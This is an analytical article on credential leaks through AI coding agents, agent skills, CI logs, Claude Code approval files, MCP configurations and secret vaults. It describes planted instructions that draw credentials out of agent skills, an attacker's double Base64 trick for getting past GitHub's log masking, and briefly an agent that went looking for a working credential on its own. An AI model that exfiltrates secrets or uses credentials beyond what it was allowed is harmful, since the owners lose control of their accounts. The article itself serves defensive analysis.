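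None of the figures measures theft. The mock credentials couldn't be used to log in anywhere, and a secret in the agent's context still has to reach a thief. Chen and colleagues write that an adversary could simply ask the agent to show the tokens, but the person talking to an agent on a private computer is normally its owner. An outsider has to get the agent to read their text and needs a way to receive the answer. Sending the answer out is easy in Claude Code, because skills there have the same network access as any other program on the computer. Skills that run through Anthropic's API have no network access.

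The 1,099 skills in the table's third row suggest that the first condition is not always enough. They showed credentials in benign runs but in none of the adversarial ones, although they were doing the same work in both. The researchers probably counted an adversarial run only if the planted instruction itself drew out a credential. If so, the instruction failed in all three attempts against each of 181 negligent skills that exposed credentials in ordinary use. Those failures are a reason not to call every leaked credential "immediately actionable", as the abstract does, although three attempts with simple wording don't show that the skills are safe. Wake Forest University's *AI agents are all the rage—but research shows they leak private data*, an announcement from a co-author's employer, goes further and applies the 89.6% to leaked credentials, although the researchers had counted skills.

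The same classification suggests that forgotten debugging lines may not fully explain the leaks. A line that always prints a token should print it in benign runs too, but only 200 negligent skills leaked in at least two benign runs, so at least 152 of the 352 skills with information exposure did not. In some of these, the line may run only after an error that the ordinary requests never caused. In others, the planted text may have led the agent to print a credential it could already access, in which case the agent's access contributed to the leak as much as the skill did. Chen and colleagues don't separate these cases.

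They also claim that 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%) can be found only by analysing the instructions and the code together. But their first filter examined the two separately, and only 111 candidates failed both checks, so at least 286 of the 397 had already looked suspicious in one or the other. A weaker claim may well be true, that a reviewer needed both the instructions and the code to decide whether a transmission was legitimate.

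### A second count

Li and colleagues looked for printed credentials in all 48,682 skills on another marketplace, ClawHub, as of March 2026, and found far fewer. Their software flagged 2,511 skills whose code might print a credential. In 433 of these, the code around the print line contained further evidence of a credential. The researchers read all 433 and confirmed 22 leaks. Most of the rest printed something harmless, such as the name of a credential, a file path or a masked preview.

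They also read a random 100 of the flagged skills that lacked such evidence and found six leaks, which suggests about 125 more across the marketplace. That would bring the total to roughly 150 skills, or 0.3%. Chen and colleagues' 352 skills are 2.1% of their sample, about seven times that rate.

Several differences could explain the gap. More than half of the ClawHub skills contain no code. Li and colleagues counted only genuine secret values, and they searched the code without running it, except in a small number of tests. They acknowledge that running the skills also finds secrets that appear only at runtime. Chen and colleagues ran theirs and added attacks, which may account for many of their cases.

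Li and colleagues reproduced three of the four printed leaks they tested in a sandbox, so the mechanism is real. How often it affects users is much less certain, because Chen and colleagues' percentages give a skill that nobody installed the same weight as a popular one.

### Why deletion was not enough

After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. Wake Forest University reports that most of the negligent vulnerabilities were fixed, but the paper gives no fix rate for the printed secrets, which are by far the larger group.

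Many of the hardcoded secrets stayed public even after their developers deleted them. Developers often distribute skills as code repositories, and anyone can make a fork, which is an independent copy. Deleting a secret from the original doesn't remove it from a fork unless the fork's owner applies the same change. Chen and colleagues found the deleted credentials in more than 50 forks. They write that these were forks of 107 repositories that had removed their secrets, but 107 is the total number of skills with hardcoded credentials, so slightly fewer may have been fully cleaned up.

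Malicious code survived in the same way. One payload had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 skill names, so a search for the original name would have missed most copies. Skills are also copied without forking. On ClawHub, Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills, and about a fifth of the groups included copies by different authors.

The abstract calls the secrets in the forks "live", but Chen and colleagues don't report testing whether the services still accepted them. The copies matter only if the developer had not rotated the credential.

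A printed secret is harder to clean up because it was never in the repository. Each user of the skill has a different token, and the copies are in that user's conversations and transcripts. If the developer removes the print line, that prevents further leaks only for users who install the new version. Users have to rotate their leaked tokens themselves, and many have no reason to suspect that a script printed them. Chen and colleagues therefore also want the agent software to remove recognisable credentials from a program's output before the model receives it, which would protect users even from skills that nobody has fixed.

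## What a partly redacted log still reveals

Build systems, which compile and test software automatically, have long masked credentials in their logs. Chen and colleagues want agent software to mask credentials similarly in a program's output. When a developer asks an agent why a build failed, the agent normally reads the log first, so any credential left unmasked enters the model's context.

If masking fails, the log contains the secret value in some form and the owner has to rotate the credential. Even when masking works as intended, the log may still show information about the secret, such as its name or last few characters. That is rarely a reason to rotate the credential, but it can help someone find the value elsewhere.

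### How GitHub Actions masks a secret

GitHub Actions runs CI jobs on GitHub, a service that hosts code. A workflow file lists the steps of each job, and a program called the runner carries them out and produces the log. The owner stores each secret in GitHub's settings under a name such as `DEPLOY_KEY`, and a job can read only the secrets that its workflow explicitly includes, as GitHub's *Secrets* explains. The runner searches the job's output for the values of those secrets and replaces each with asterisks.

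A job may also obtain a new secret while running, for example by logging in to a service and receiving a token. The workflow then has to register the value with the `add-mask` command. GitHub's *About workflow commands* tells developers to do this before anything prints the value, and to repeat it in every job that uses the value. GitHub also masks some types of credential that nobody has registered. Its *Secrets reference* lists these types, which include database connection strings, several kinds of Microsoft Azure key and GitHub's own tokens.

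GitHub warns that masking is not guaranteed, because it relies largely on exact matches. If a program prints a secret in another encoding, masking may miss it unless the workflow has also registered the encoded version. The same is true of a value that a job derives from a secret, such as a login token signed with a private key.

Structured data causes a similar problem. Suppose an owner stores a username, password and web address together as one secret in JSON, a common format for labelled data. The runner looks for the whole block of text, so it misses the password if a step extracts and prints it, as SonarSource, a maker of code-checking tools, points out. GitHub therefore advises owners to store each sensitive value as a separate secret.

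The runner also can mask only the secrets used in the current job. If one job writes a password to a file and a later job prints the file, the later job's runner may have no record of the password and so fail to mask it.

Redaction that searches for the exact secret can also miss a fragment of it. A developer whose login keeps failing may print the first few characters of the key to check that the job received the right one, and an agent working on the same problem could easily do the same. Those characters then appear in the log, although the full key would have been masked.

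### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025 an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on, or action, that workflows use to list which files a proposed change affects. The attacker's code defeated the masking of secrets in workflow logs. More than 23,000 repositories used the action. No AI agent caused the incident, but an agent asked to diagnose a failed build might read a log with secrets exposed in this way.

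According to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025), the attacker's code entered the project at 16:57 UTC on 14 March and ended up in all 361 tagged versions of the action. A tag is a label for a version of the code, and anyone with write access to the project can move it to a different version. A workflow that had used the same tag for years would therefore have run the new code without its owner changing anything.

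The attacker could move the tags because of an earlier leak. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the leak to an action from another project, reviewdog. One of tj-actions' jobs depended on that action, and the attacker's altered version exposed the job's secrets. These included the project bot account's personal access token, a long-lived type of GitHub token that acts for a user. A later edition dates the start of the attack to November 2024.

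GitHub's advisory on the incident, reproduced in the public vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), describes a script that read secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the build log. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, adds that the script looked for entries marked as secret, each with a name and a value. The runner presumably keeps those marks so that it can identify what to mask. They let the attacker pick out the secrets without knowing their names in advance. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, tokens for the software registry npm and private RSA keys among the exposed types.

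The masking missed the secrets because the script had encoded the output twice in Base64, which writes any data using 64 ordinary characters. Anyone can reverse Base64 with a standard command, because it isn't encryption. Encoding the word `secret` once gives `c2VjcmV0`, and encoding that result gives `YzJWamNtVjA=`.

One round of Base64 encoding might not have been enough to get past the runner's masking. An older edition of GitHub's documentation, for the version that companies run on their own servers, describes masking of both exact matches and common encodings such as Base64. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub action tool spied out secrets*, the second round was meant to stop security tools from recognising and filtering the values. It also hid GitHub's own tokens, which the runner is supposed to mask even when nobody has registered them.

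Better matching would have caught this script, but a determined attacker could have used another transformation or sent the secrets over the network without printing them. According to the older documentation, masking is meant to prevent accidental disclosure. It was not designed to handle code that can read the runner's memory.

### How many repositories leaked secrets

The 23,000 figure is the number of repositories that used the action. SC Media reports it as the number whose secrets leaked, which is far too high. The attack lasted less than two days, and a repository was exposed only if one of its jobs ran the altered code during that time and had secrets to print.

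SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* reports that the security company Endor Labs found 218 repositories had leaked secrets. GitGuardian counted workflow runs instead. It found 1,104 in the relevant period, of which 276 showed signs of the attack. Of those 276, 15 had no secrets to expose. The two companies' counts are compatible, since one repository can have several affected runs. The true total may be higher, because owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs when GitGuardian looked, and its analysis covered only public logs. Private repositories could run the same code, but only people with access to them could read the logs.

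GitGuardian found 603 exposed secrets. Of these, 466 (77%) were tokens that GitHub creates for a single job and that expire when the job ends or after 24 hours. They usually have narrow permissions unless the owner has widened them. The other 137 included AWS keys, personal access tokens and credentials for Docker Hub, a registry of packaged software.

StepSecurity (2025), the company that discovered the attack, found no evidence that the code had sent secrets to an outside server. The attacker had to collect them from the logs, and anyone else could also read them if the logs were public. GitGuardian suggests that this slow method points to a specific target rather than mass theft. This fits Unit 42's finding that the attacker first went after the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase but did not manage to use its secrets.

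### What the owners rotated

The maintainers of tj-actions revoked the stolen personal access token, changed the bot account's password and added a passkey, which allows login without a password. GitHub suspended the project while the maintainers reversed the changes, then restored it on 15 March, according to The Record's *GitHub restores code following malicious changes to tj-actions tool*. The advisory told users to check their logs from those two days and rotate any secrets they found there and, as a precaution, any others that might have been exposed.

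It is less clear how many users did so. GitGuardian could confirm only 1% of the leaked secrets as still valid when it tested them, and takes this as a sign that owners had acted in time. But most of the secrets would have expired on their own. The 1% is about six of 603 secrets, and if all six were among the 137 other secrets, roughly 4% of those were still usable. Some others may also have been valid in ways GitGuardian couldn't test.

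### What an agent would have read

An agent investigating one of these builds would have seen a long string of apparently random characters in the middle of the log. It might have ignored the string, or it might have decoded it, since an unexplained string in a failed build is reasonable to investigate. Decoding it would have put the names and values of the job's secrets into the agent's context as plain text.

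The secret would be exposed even if nobody decoded the string, because the encoded version would still be in the agent's transcripts. A filter that looks for the usual opening characters of an API key would miss the encoded string, just as the runner did. GitHub recommends deleting the log and rotating the secret, but deleting the log would not remove the string from the transcripts.

Most of the temporary tokens would have expired before anyone investigated a failed build, so the danger would have come from the longer-lived credentials, such as the AWS keys.

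### How much of a secret a log can safely show

GitHub's mask replaces the whole value, but other programs often leave a few characters visible so that people can tell credentials apart. Whether this is safe depends on how many values the hidden part could have. If each character was chosen at random from *s* symbols and *h* characters are hidden, there are *s*ʰ possibilities. Security engineers usually express this in bits, as *h* × log₂ *s*, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Each hidden character adds about 5.95 bits if it was chosen from the 62 letters and digits, and about 6.55 bits if it was chosen from the 94 printable symbols on a keyboard.

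| Secret | Shown | Hidden | Possibilities left | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token of 30 characters, 62 symbols | 0 | 30 | 5.9 × 10⁵³ | 179 |
| The same token | 8 | 22 | 2.7 × 10³⁹ | 131 |
| Password of 8 characters, 94 symbols | 0 | 8 | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ | 52 |
| The same password | 4 | 4 | 78 million | 26 |

Showing eight characters of the token reveals 48 bits, but guessing the rest remains impractical. A computer that tested a trillion candidates per second would need more than 10¹⁹ years to try them all, and no service would answer requests at that rate.

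Showing half of the password is a serious mistake. A login page that blocks repeated failures would still offer some protection, but a thief who has stolen the service's hashes, the scrambled form in which it stores passwords, can test guesses on their own computer. At a million guesses per second, trying every eight-character password would take about 190 years. If the thief already knows four of the characters, trying every possibility for the other four would take 78 seconds. The owner should treat this password as leaked, even though the masking program worked as designed.

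The calculation assumes that the hidden characters are random. People tend to choose words, names and dates, so a password made up by a person will usually have far fewer likely completions. Some of a token's visible characters may be fixed. The temporary GitHub tokens in the tj-actions logs all began with `ghs_`, for example, so showing those four characters reveals the type of token without making the rest easier to guess. Some tokens also end with a checksum, a few characters computed from the others. If the mask leaves the checksum visible, a guesser can use it to reject most wrong candidates without contacting the service.

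### Why the count fails for private keys

A partly masked private key can be much less safe than the number of hidden characters suggests, because the parts of the key are mathematically related. An RSA private key, one of the types exposed in March 2025, is based on two large prime numbers. Their product is part of the public key, which anyone may have, so someone who learns one prime can find the other by division, even if the rest of the file is masked.

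A fraction of one prime is enough to recover the key. Coppersmith showed in 1996 that half of a prime's bits, if they all come from the same end of the number, allow efficient recovery of the rest. In a common key size each prime has 1,024 bits, so 512 are enough. The usual key file is written in Base64, with six bits to a character, so those 512 bits take up about 86 of roughly 1,600 characters. A mask could therefore hide some 95% of the file, which is more than 1,500 characters and far too many to guess, and still expose the key if it left the wrong lines visible.

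Heninger and Shacham (2009), in *Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits*, studied keys with bits missing at scattered positions. The standard format stores several secret numbers that can be calculated from one another, and this redundancy let them recover a whole key from a random 27% of its bits if its public exponent was small. That exponent is part of the public key and is small in almost all keys in use. They had in mind keys read from the fading memory of a computer that had just been switched off. A log usually hides one continuous stretch of the key, so Coppersmith's result is the closer match.

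*Recovering Cryptographic Keys from Partial Information, by Example*, a 2020 survey by De Micheli and Heninger, also covers elliptic-curve keys, which are much shorter than RSA keys and don't repeat their contents. If a continuous stretch of *m* bits is missing from such a key, known methods can find it in about 2^(*m*/2) steps rather than 2^*m*. An ordinary computer can do the roughly 2^40 steps needed to recover 80 hidden bits, so logs should not contain any part of a private key.

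### What a well-masked log still gives away

Suppose a job fails while uploading a new release, and the log masks every character of its credential. The log may still show the secret's name (`DEPLOY_KEY`), the service that received the request and the account the job used. It also identifies the job and the step that received the secret, and an error message may show that the key expired on 3 March. An agent can use these details to tell the owner which key to renew without seeing its value.

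The same details would help an agent that decided to look for a working credential itself, as Crane says the PocketOS agent did. It would know what name to search for, which service to try the credential on, and which job it could change to use the secret.

A masked log entry can still reveal what kind of secret it hides or when the job obtained it. OX Security's account of the tj-actions attack includes a leaked entry with most of the value replaced by asterisks. The remaining label and the opening `ghs_` identify the value as a temporary GitHub token, which lasts 24 hours at most. NixCI, another build system, replaces a value registered during a job with a label containing "DYNAMIC_SECRET", which shows that the job obtained the value while it was running.

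A masked secret is easier to guess when it is an ordinary word. If an owner registers a customer's name as a secret, asterisks will replace the name wherever it occurs, and a reader may be able to guess it from the surrounding sentences. Masking a very short value wherever it occurs would make a log unreadable. According to NixCI's *Dynamic Secret Scrubbing*, NixCI therefore ignores any value of fewer than five characters, so it leaves a four-digit PIN unmasked.

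A visible fragment is the most useful clue for a search. Eight characters of the 30-character token are more than enough to recognise it in a file, though they don't help anyone guess the other 22. The chance that an unrelated random token has the same eight characters in the same places is one in 62⁸, or about one in 218 trillion. An agent that has seen the fragment and can read the developer's files could therefore find the full token among thousands of others.

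Owners also use fragments to identify which of several tokens a failing job used before they rotate one. A separate identifier, such as a number the service assigns to each token, would work just as well without giving anyone part of the secret to search for.

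## Secrets saved in an agent's own settings: the Claude Code approval files

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user for permission before it runs most shell commands, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported that Claude Code had saved passwords and API keys in plain text when users chose this answer, and that more than 1,100 of the resulting files were public on GitHub.

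### How an approval stores a password

*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a typical case in which a developer asks Claude Code to look something up in a staging database. The model writes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration, and the agent software asks whether to run it. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves the whole command, including the password, as a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder.

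Other rules record only a pattern. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a sample file with one rule of each kind. One, `npm test:*`, allows any command that begins with `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The other is a complete web request with a dummy GitLab token in its header.

According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The agent software causes the behaviour because it writes the rule regardless of which model wrote the command. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents, and Cornelißen reports that only Claude Code saved the full command by default.

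The rule still applies in later sessions, but an exact rule matches only when the model writes the same command again, which requires the password to be in its context again. The model can get the password from where it found it before or from the settings file, so the password remains available even after the developer removes it from the project's configuration.

An exact rule alone is of little use to someone who steers the agent, because it lets only one command run without approval. Using the password for anything else takes a different command, which would normally need the user's approval again. But many developers have also approved broad rules. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 public copies of the file and found that developers were giving Claude Code extensive rights to download content from the web and to read, write and delete files without asking. In a project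 with rules like these, an agent may be able to read a saved password and use it without anyone's approval.

### How the file becomes public

The file is meant to stay on one machine. When Claude Code first writes it in a project that uses git, it adds the file to the list of files to ignore in the user's personal git settings on that computer, according to Anthropic's documentation as reported in Menow's *Claude Code*. It doesn't add the file to any `.gitignore` in the project, a separate ignore list that is included in every copy of the code.

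According to Apiiro's report, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, this protection doesn't cover a folder that becomes a repository later, a copy of the project on another machine, or a file that someone has already committed. In these cases, a developer who commits every changed file will include the approvals, and anyone can read them once the developer pushes to a public repository. A post on ironPeak describes approving commands after half a second's glance, and only later noticing a committed settings file with secrets in it.

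The file can also leak through a published package, because Git's per-user ignore list doesn't control what goes into one. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, from another security company, Lakera, describes how the file ends up on the npm registry. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of the files, or one in 13, held credentials.

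### What Apiiro found

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). It found 104,185 copies of the approval file and identified at least one real secret in 1,122 of them, or 1.1%. These files were in 1,105 repositories and held 1,379 distinct secrets.

More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. They included 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a database hosting service. Apiiro also found 43 logins for public servers, some with the administrator's password, and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected. One had exposed the owner password for a medical records application's database.

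Apiiro then searched older versions of the file, a separate settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved conversations with agents. This brought the total to 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,160 additional secrets, which would mean the current files held 1,379. InfoQ gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the current files, but that is the number of files.

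The 1.1% applies only to published files. Private files may contain secrets more or less often, and a search of GitHub can't show which. The risk seems to grow with use. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

Apiiro classified the secrets by format and context and didn't test whether they worked, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian did test the credentials in a separate count, also reported by Infobae. That count covered everything pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including material since deleted. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials from approval files, of which 5,343 (17%) worked when detected. The longer period and the deleted material probably explain much of the difference from Apiiro's total.

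### Who committed the files

In 539 of the 1,105 repositories (49%), Claude was listed as a co-author of a commit that changed the approval file. Claude Code can add this credit to commits it helps make. Cybernews concludes that Claude itself committed many of the exposed files. That may be true, but the figure doesn't prove that Claude published the secrets. The co-authored commit may have changed a different line of the file, and the secret may have been added in another commit. The developer may also have told the agent to commit everything.

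The 49% figure also doesn't show that Claude is more likely than a person to commit the file. That would require knowing what share of the other commits in these repositories carry the label. If about half do, 49% is roughly what one would expect by chance.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded to the findings on Hacker News. He argued that the exposed files "were manually created and checked in", because Claude Code excludes the file from git when creating it. But the label is evidence that the agent took part in many of the commits. GitGuardian also examined about 3,000 appearances of secrets in these files, and every one was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Developers could have committed such files by hand, but they probably didn't write the rules by hand. The gaps in the exclusion explain the leaks better than Cherny's account does.

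Cherny acknowledged that Claude Code had never removed secrets from what it saves. He recommended that developers use auto mode, which doesn't require them to maintain lists of approved commands, and turn on secret scanning at their code host. When a reader pointed out that auto mode could cause the same exposure, he answered "Yeah good catch". His team planned to try having auto mode catch such commands and adding a basic secret scanner to Claude Code. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, but Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo* reports that neither change had a date.

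The leaks had already become much rarer by then. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why and refers the question to Anthropic. Claude Code can't have stopped saving secrets altogether, because Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in late September.

### Why scanners missed many of the secrets

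Developers can scan their code for secrets before they publish it. Apiiro tried two popular scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215 of the files, so only 300 were flagged by both. A developer who relied on just one of the scanners would have missed more than 40% of the files.

Scanners look mainly for known formats, such as the prefix a provider gives all its keys, and for long random strings. A database password in a command fits neither pattern. Apiiro's report describes it as "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line".

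A common way to recognise random strings is to calculate their Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are the symbol *i*. A 30-character token with no repeated characters scores log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits per character. An eight-character string can't score more than 3, even if a computer chose it at random, and the word `customer` also scores 3. An entropy threshold low enough to flag every eight-character password would therefore also flag many harmless words.

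The surrounding text is a better guide. In a command that begins with `PGPASSWORD=`, the text that follows is a password for the database program PostgreSQL. But each program accepts passwords in its own way, so a scanner needs a separate rule for each. This weakness is older than coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* (2025), GitGuardian found that secrets without a standard pattern made up more than half of all detected leaks.

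Apiiro sells security software, so it has an interest in showing that free scanners fall short. Even so, its test may overstate how well the free scanners perform. A scanner got credit for a file if it flagged anything in it, even if it missed a second secret, and the test left out any file whose secrets Apiiro's own method missed.

### Secrets in MCP configuration files

An MCP configuration file lists the servers an agent can connect to and has fields for the credentials those servers require. The agent software normally passes these credentials to the servers, so the model doesn't receive them unless the agent opens the file. Teams often share the file so that everyone has the same tools.

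Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes a study of about 82,000 such files from public GitHub repositories, which Hush Security published in September 2026. The researchers recorded whether each credential slot held an actual credential, a reference to one stored elsewhere, a placeholder or nothing, and found that 12% held an actual credential. That figure is a share of all slots, including empty ones and placeholders, so the share of files that exposed a secret may be different.

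Of these literal secrets, 55% had no format that identified a vendor, including the 31% that Hush classified as bearer tokens for companies' internal MCP servers. A scanner that relies on vendors' formats would miss both these tokens and short passwords. An entropy check may catch the tokens, which can be long and random, but would miss a short password.

Hush also estimated how much harm the credentials could do. Of the credentials whose scope it could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials whose type had a defined expiry policy, 80% didn't expire by default. Hush judged this from the type of credential and never tried to log in, so some may no longer have worked.

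Hush calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's search leaves out forks and limits the results for each query. That is reasonable for the number of exposed secrets, but the 12% is a proportion, which could be higher or lower among the files the search left out.

GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. It partly blames setup guides that tell developers to paste credentials into these files. People make the same mistake with instruction files, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* reports that a person had typed in the key in more than 80% of cases.

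The three kinds of file expose secrets to the model differently:

| File | How the secret usually gets there | When the model receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval file | The software saves a command the user approved | When it writes the command or opens the file |
| MCP configuration | A developer pastes it in | Only if the agent opens the file |
| Instruction file | A developer pastes it in | At the start of every session |

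### Leak rates for commits made with Claude Code

GitGuardian also measured how often commits leak secrets anywhere in the code. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a failure of the tool, because developers still decide what to push. Help Net Security likewise writes in *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* that the result "isn't about one assistant being uniquely careless" and points to how quickly developers now build and commit prototypes.

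Several things could explain the difference. People may use Claude Code more for new projects that connect to outside services, which need more keys than documentation fixes do. If its commits are also larger, each has more places where a secret could appear. A fairer test would compare commits of similar size in similar projects, or commits by the same developers with and without the agent.

Apiiro, Hush and GitGuardian all sell security products. Their percentages have different denominators (published approval files, credential slots and commits), so they can't be used to tell which practice leaks most. All three looked at public code, where owners have the most reason to be careful. GitGuardian reports that 32.2% of internal repositories contain at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to companies that use its scanner, so they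 may not be typical either.

### Removing the secrets

Apiiro advises developers to first rotate every credential the approval file has ever held and then clean up the file, because git keeps older versions. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 MCP configurations and found 243 in which a secret was gone from the current file but present in an older one. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from approval files in public images on Docker Hub, and one token appeared in 559 versions of a single image.

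To prevent new leaks, a team can add the approval file to the project's own `.gitignore`. GitLab also lets administrators set a rule that rejects any push that adds a file with that name. The rule doesn't check changes to a file that git already tracks, so GitLab tells administrators to remove existing copies first.

These measures keep the file out of the repository but leave the password on the developer's machine. Apiiro suggests approving patterns instead of exact commands, which can keep the password out of the rule but also lets the agent do more without asking. For example, a pattern that allows every command for a database program also allows deletions. Apiiro also suggests putting the secret in an environment variable and referring to it by name in the command. If the user permanently approves that command, Claude Code saves the variable's name instead of the secret.

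## Giving the agent a name instead of the secret: a vault experiment

If a developer follows Apiiro's suggestion and puts a secret in an environment variable, the model can write commands that contain only the variable's name. Whether this keeps the secret from the agent depends on what replaces the name with the value, which can be the agent's own shell or a separate program that adds the credential after the request has left the agent's environment. Corvic, which makes a vault of the second kind, tested its own product in September 2026.

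### Four kinds of reference

A secret reference points to a secret without containing it. One of the four kinds that agents commonly work with is the connector identifier. It names a connector, which is a configured link to an outside service, and the platform supplies the login for that service.

| Reference | Example | What usually turns it into the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variable name | `$WIKI_TOKEN` | The shell, or any program that reads the variable |
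| Vault path | `op://Work/Anthropic/credential` | The vault's own program, once somebody has logged in to it |
| Placeholder | `sbx-cs-` and some random characters | A program that handles the agent's network traffic |
| Connector identifier | The name of a link to GitHub | The platform that sends the request |

The same kind of reference can be safe in one setup and unsafe in another. Docker's *Manage credentials*, the documentation for a sandbox that runs coding agents, describes a setup in which the owner registers a vault path on their own computer, outside the sandbox, and only that computer looks up the value. But an agent that can run the vault's program itself can retrieve the value if somebody has already logged in.

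### One request through each design

Suppose an agent has to ask GitHub which account it is using. GitHub answers only if the request carries a valid token.

**The shell fills in the value.** The owner puts the token in a variable named `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The model writes a command that includes the name, and the shell replaces the name with the token when it runs the command. GitHub's reply enters the context, but the token doesn't. However, the shell makes the same replacement in every command, including one that prints the variable or sends it to another site. ZenML, which makes tools for AI developers, describes an agent that puts the token in a web address, so the token ends up in someone else's server log. This triggers no alarm because the agent is using the same shell it uses for its real work.

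**A tool's code fills in the value.** The model calls a tool for looking up the account, and the tool's code reads the token from the variable and sends the request. Auth0, which sells login services, warns in *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* that developers mistakenly list the key among the tool's inputs, and then have to put its value in the model's instructions so that the model can supply it. In the corrected version, only the tool's code handles the key. Auth0 concludes that a secret can safely be on the same machine as the agent, or even readable by the same process, as long as it stays out of the model's context. That is true of an agent that can act only through such tools, but a coding agent with a shell may be able to print the variable that the tool reads.

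**A proxy swaps in the real token.** A proxy is a program that passes on network traffic. Docker runs the agent inside a sandbox and the proxy outside it, on the owner's computer. The variable in the sandbox holds only a placeholder. When the agent sends its request, the proxy intercepts it and checks that the address may receive this token. It then writes the real token into the authentication header and forwards the request to GitHub.

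Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can't normally change a header. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that to do this, the proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, and the agent's environment must trust the proxy's certificate. The guide's alternative is a tool that passes the request to a service outside the sandbox, which logs in itself. This avoids the decryption, but somebody has to write the tool.

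**A platform attaches the login to a connector.** In Corvic's vault, the code the agent runs receives a list of connector identifiers and sends GitHub a request without a login. The platform adds the token to the outgoing request if its destination is the address configured for that connector.

The last two designs work only if the agent can't tamper with the program that looks up the secret. Docker lets an owner register a command that fetches the secret, and the owner's computer runs that command when the proxy needs the secret. Docker tells owners to keep any program the command uses outside the folders the agent can write to, because otherwise the agent could change the program and the owner's computer would run the altered version outside the sandbox.

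The service can also send the secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For secrets that owners set up themselves, Docker's proxy searches the reply for the value and three encoded forms of it, and masks any it finds. Docker warns that this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service might change the value in some other way, such as splitting it across fields.

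### Sixteen probes of Corvic's vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), all of whom work for Corvic, report two experiments with Corvic Security Vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. On 27 September 2026, they used their own account to run test code in Corvic's Python sandbox. One experiment gave the code only a connector to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other gave it only a connector to GitHub. They ran 16 probes, or individual checks, and fixed the expected result of each in advance.

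A vault that never sent a credential would never leak one, so the team needed a positive control, a call that had to succeed. The code requested the current account from GitHub without supplying a login. GitHub returned an account, which means something outside the code had added a valid credential.

The negative controls were sites that should not have received the credential. Three were echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, and none of their replies contained a login header or anything that looked like a token. The code also requested OpenAI's list of models and got a missing-login error, even with the GitHub connector attached. So the vault was not adding the GitHub token to every request that left the sandbox.

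Other probes searched the sandbox itself for credentials. None of its 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or a value in a known credential format. The team also checked for 12 files where programs often keep credentials, and none existed. The request to GitHub had no login header when the code prepared it, so the vault must have added one later. Finally, the team tried two metadata addresses, where a program running in a cloud can request its machine's credentials, but both attempts timed out after six seconds.

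All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the code's request to FRED failed. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the connector was set to send it in a header, so FRED replied that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues stress that the failure disclosed no credential. They scored the connectors' function separately from their security, and their category for working connectors contains only the successful GitHub call. The perfect score therefore doesn't reflect that one of the two connectors didn't work.

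The failure also weakens the rest of the FRED experiment. FRED would probably have sent the same reply whether the vault had put the key in the wrong place or left it out. Without a successful call, the echo services may have received no key because the vault was selective or because it wasn't sending one at all. The evidence that the vault is selective comes mainly from the GitHub experiment, which used two echo services and one unrelated site.

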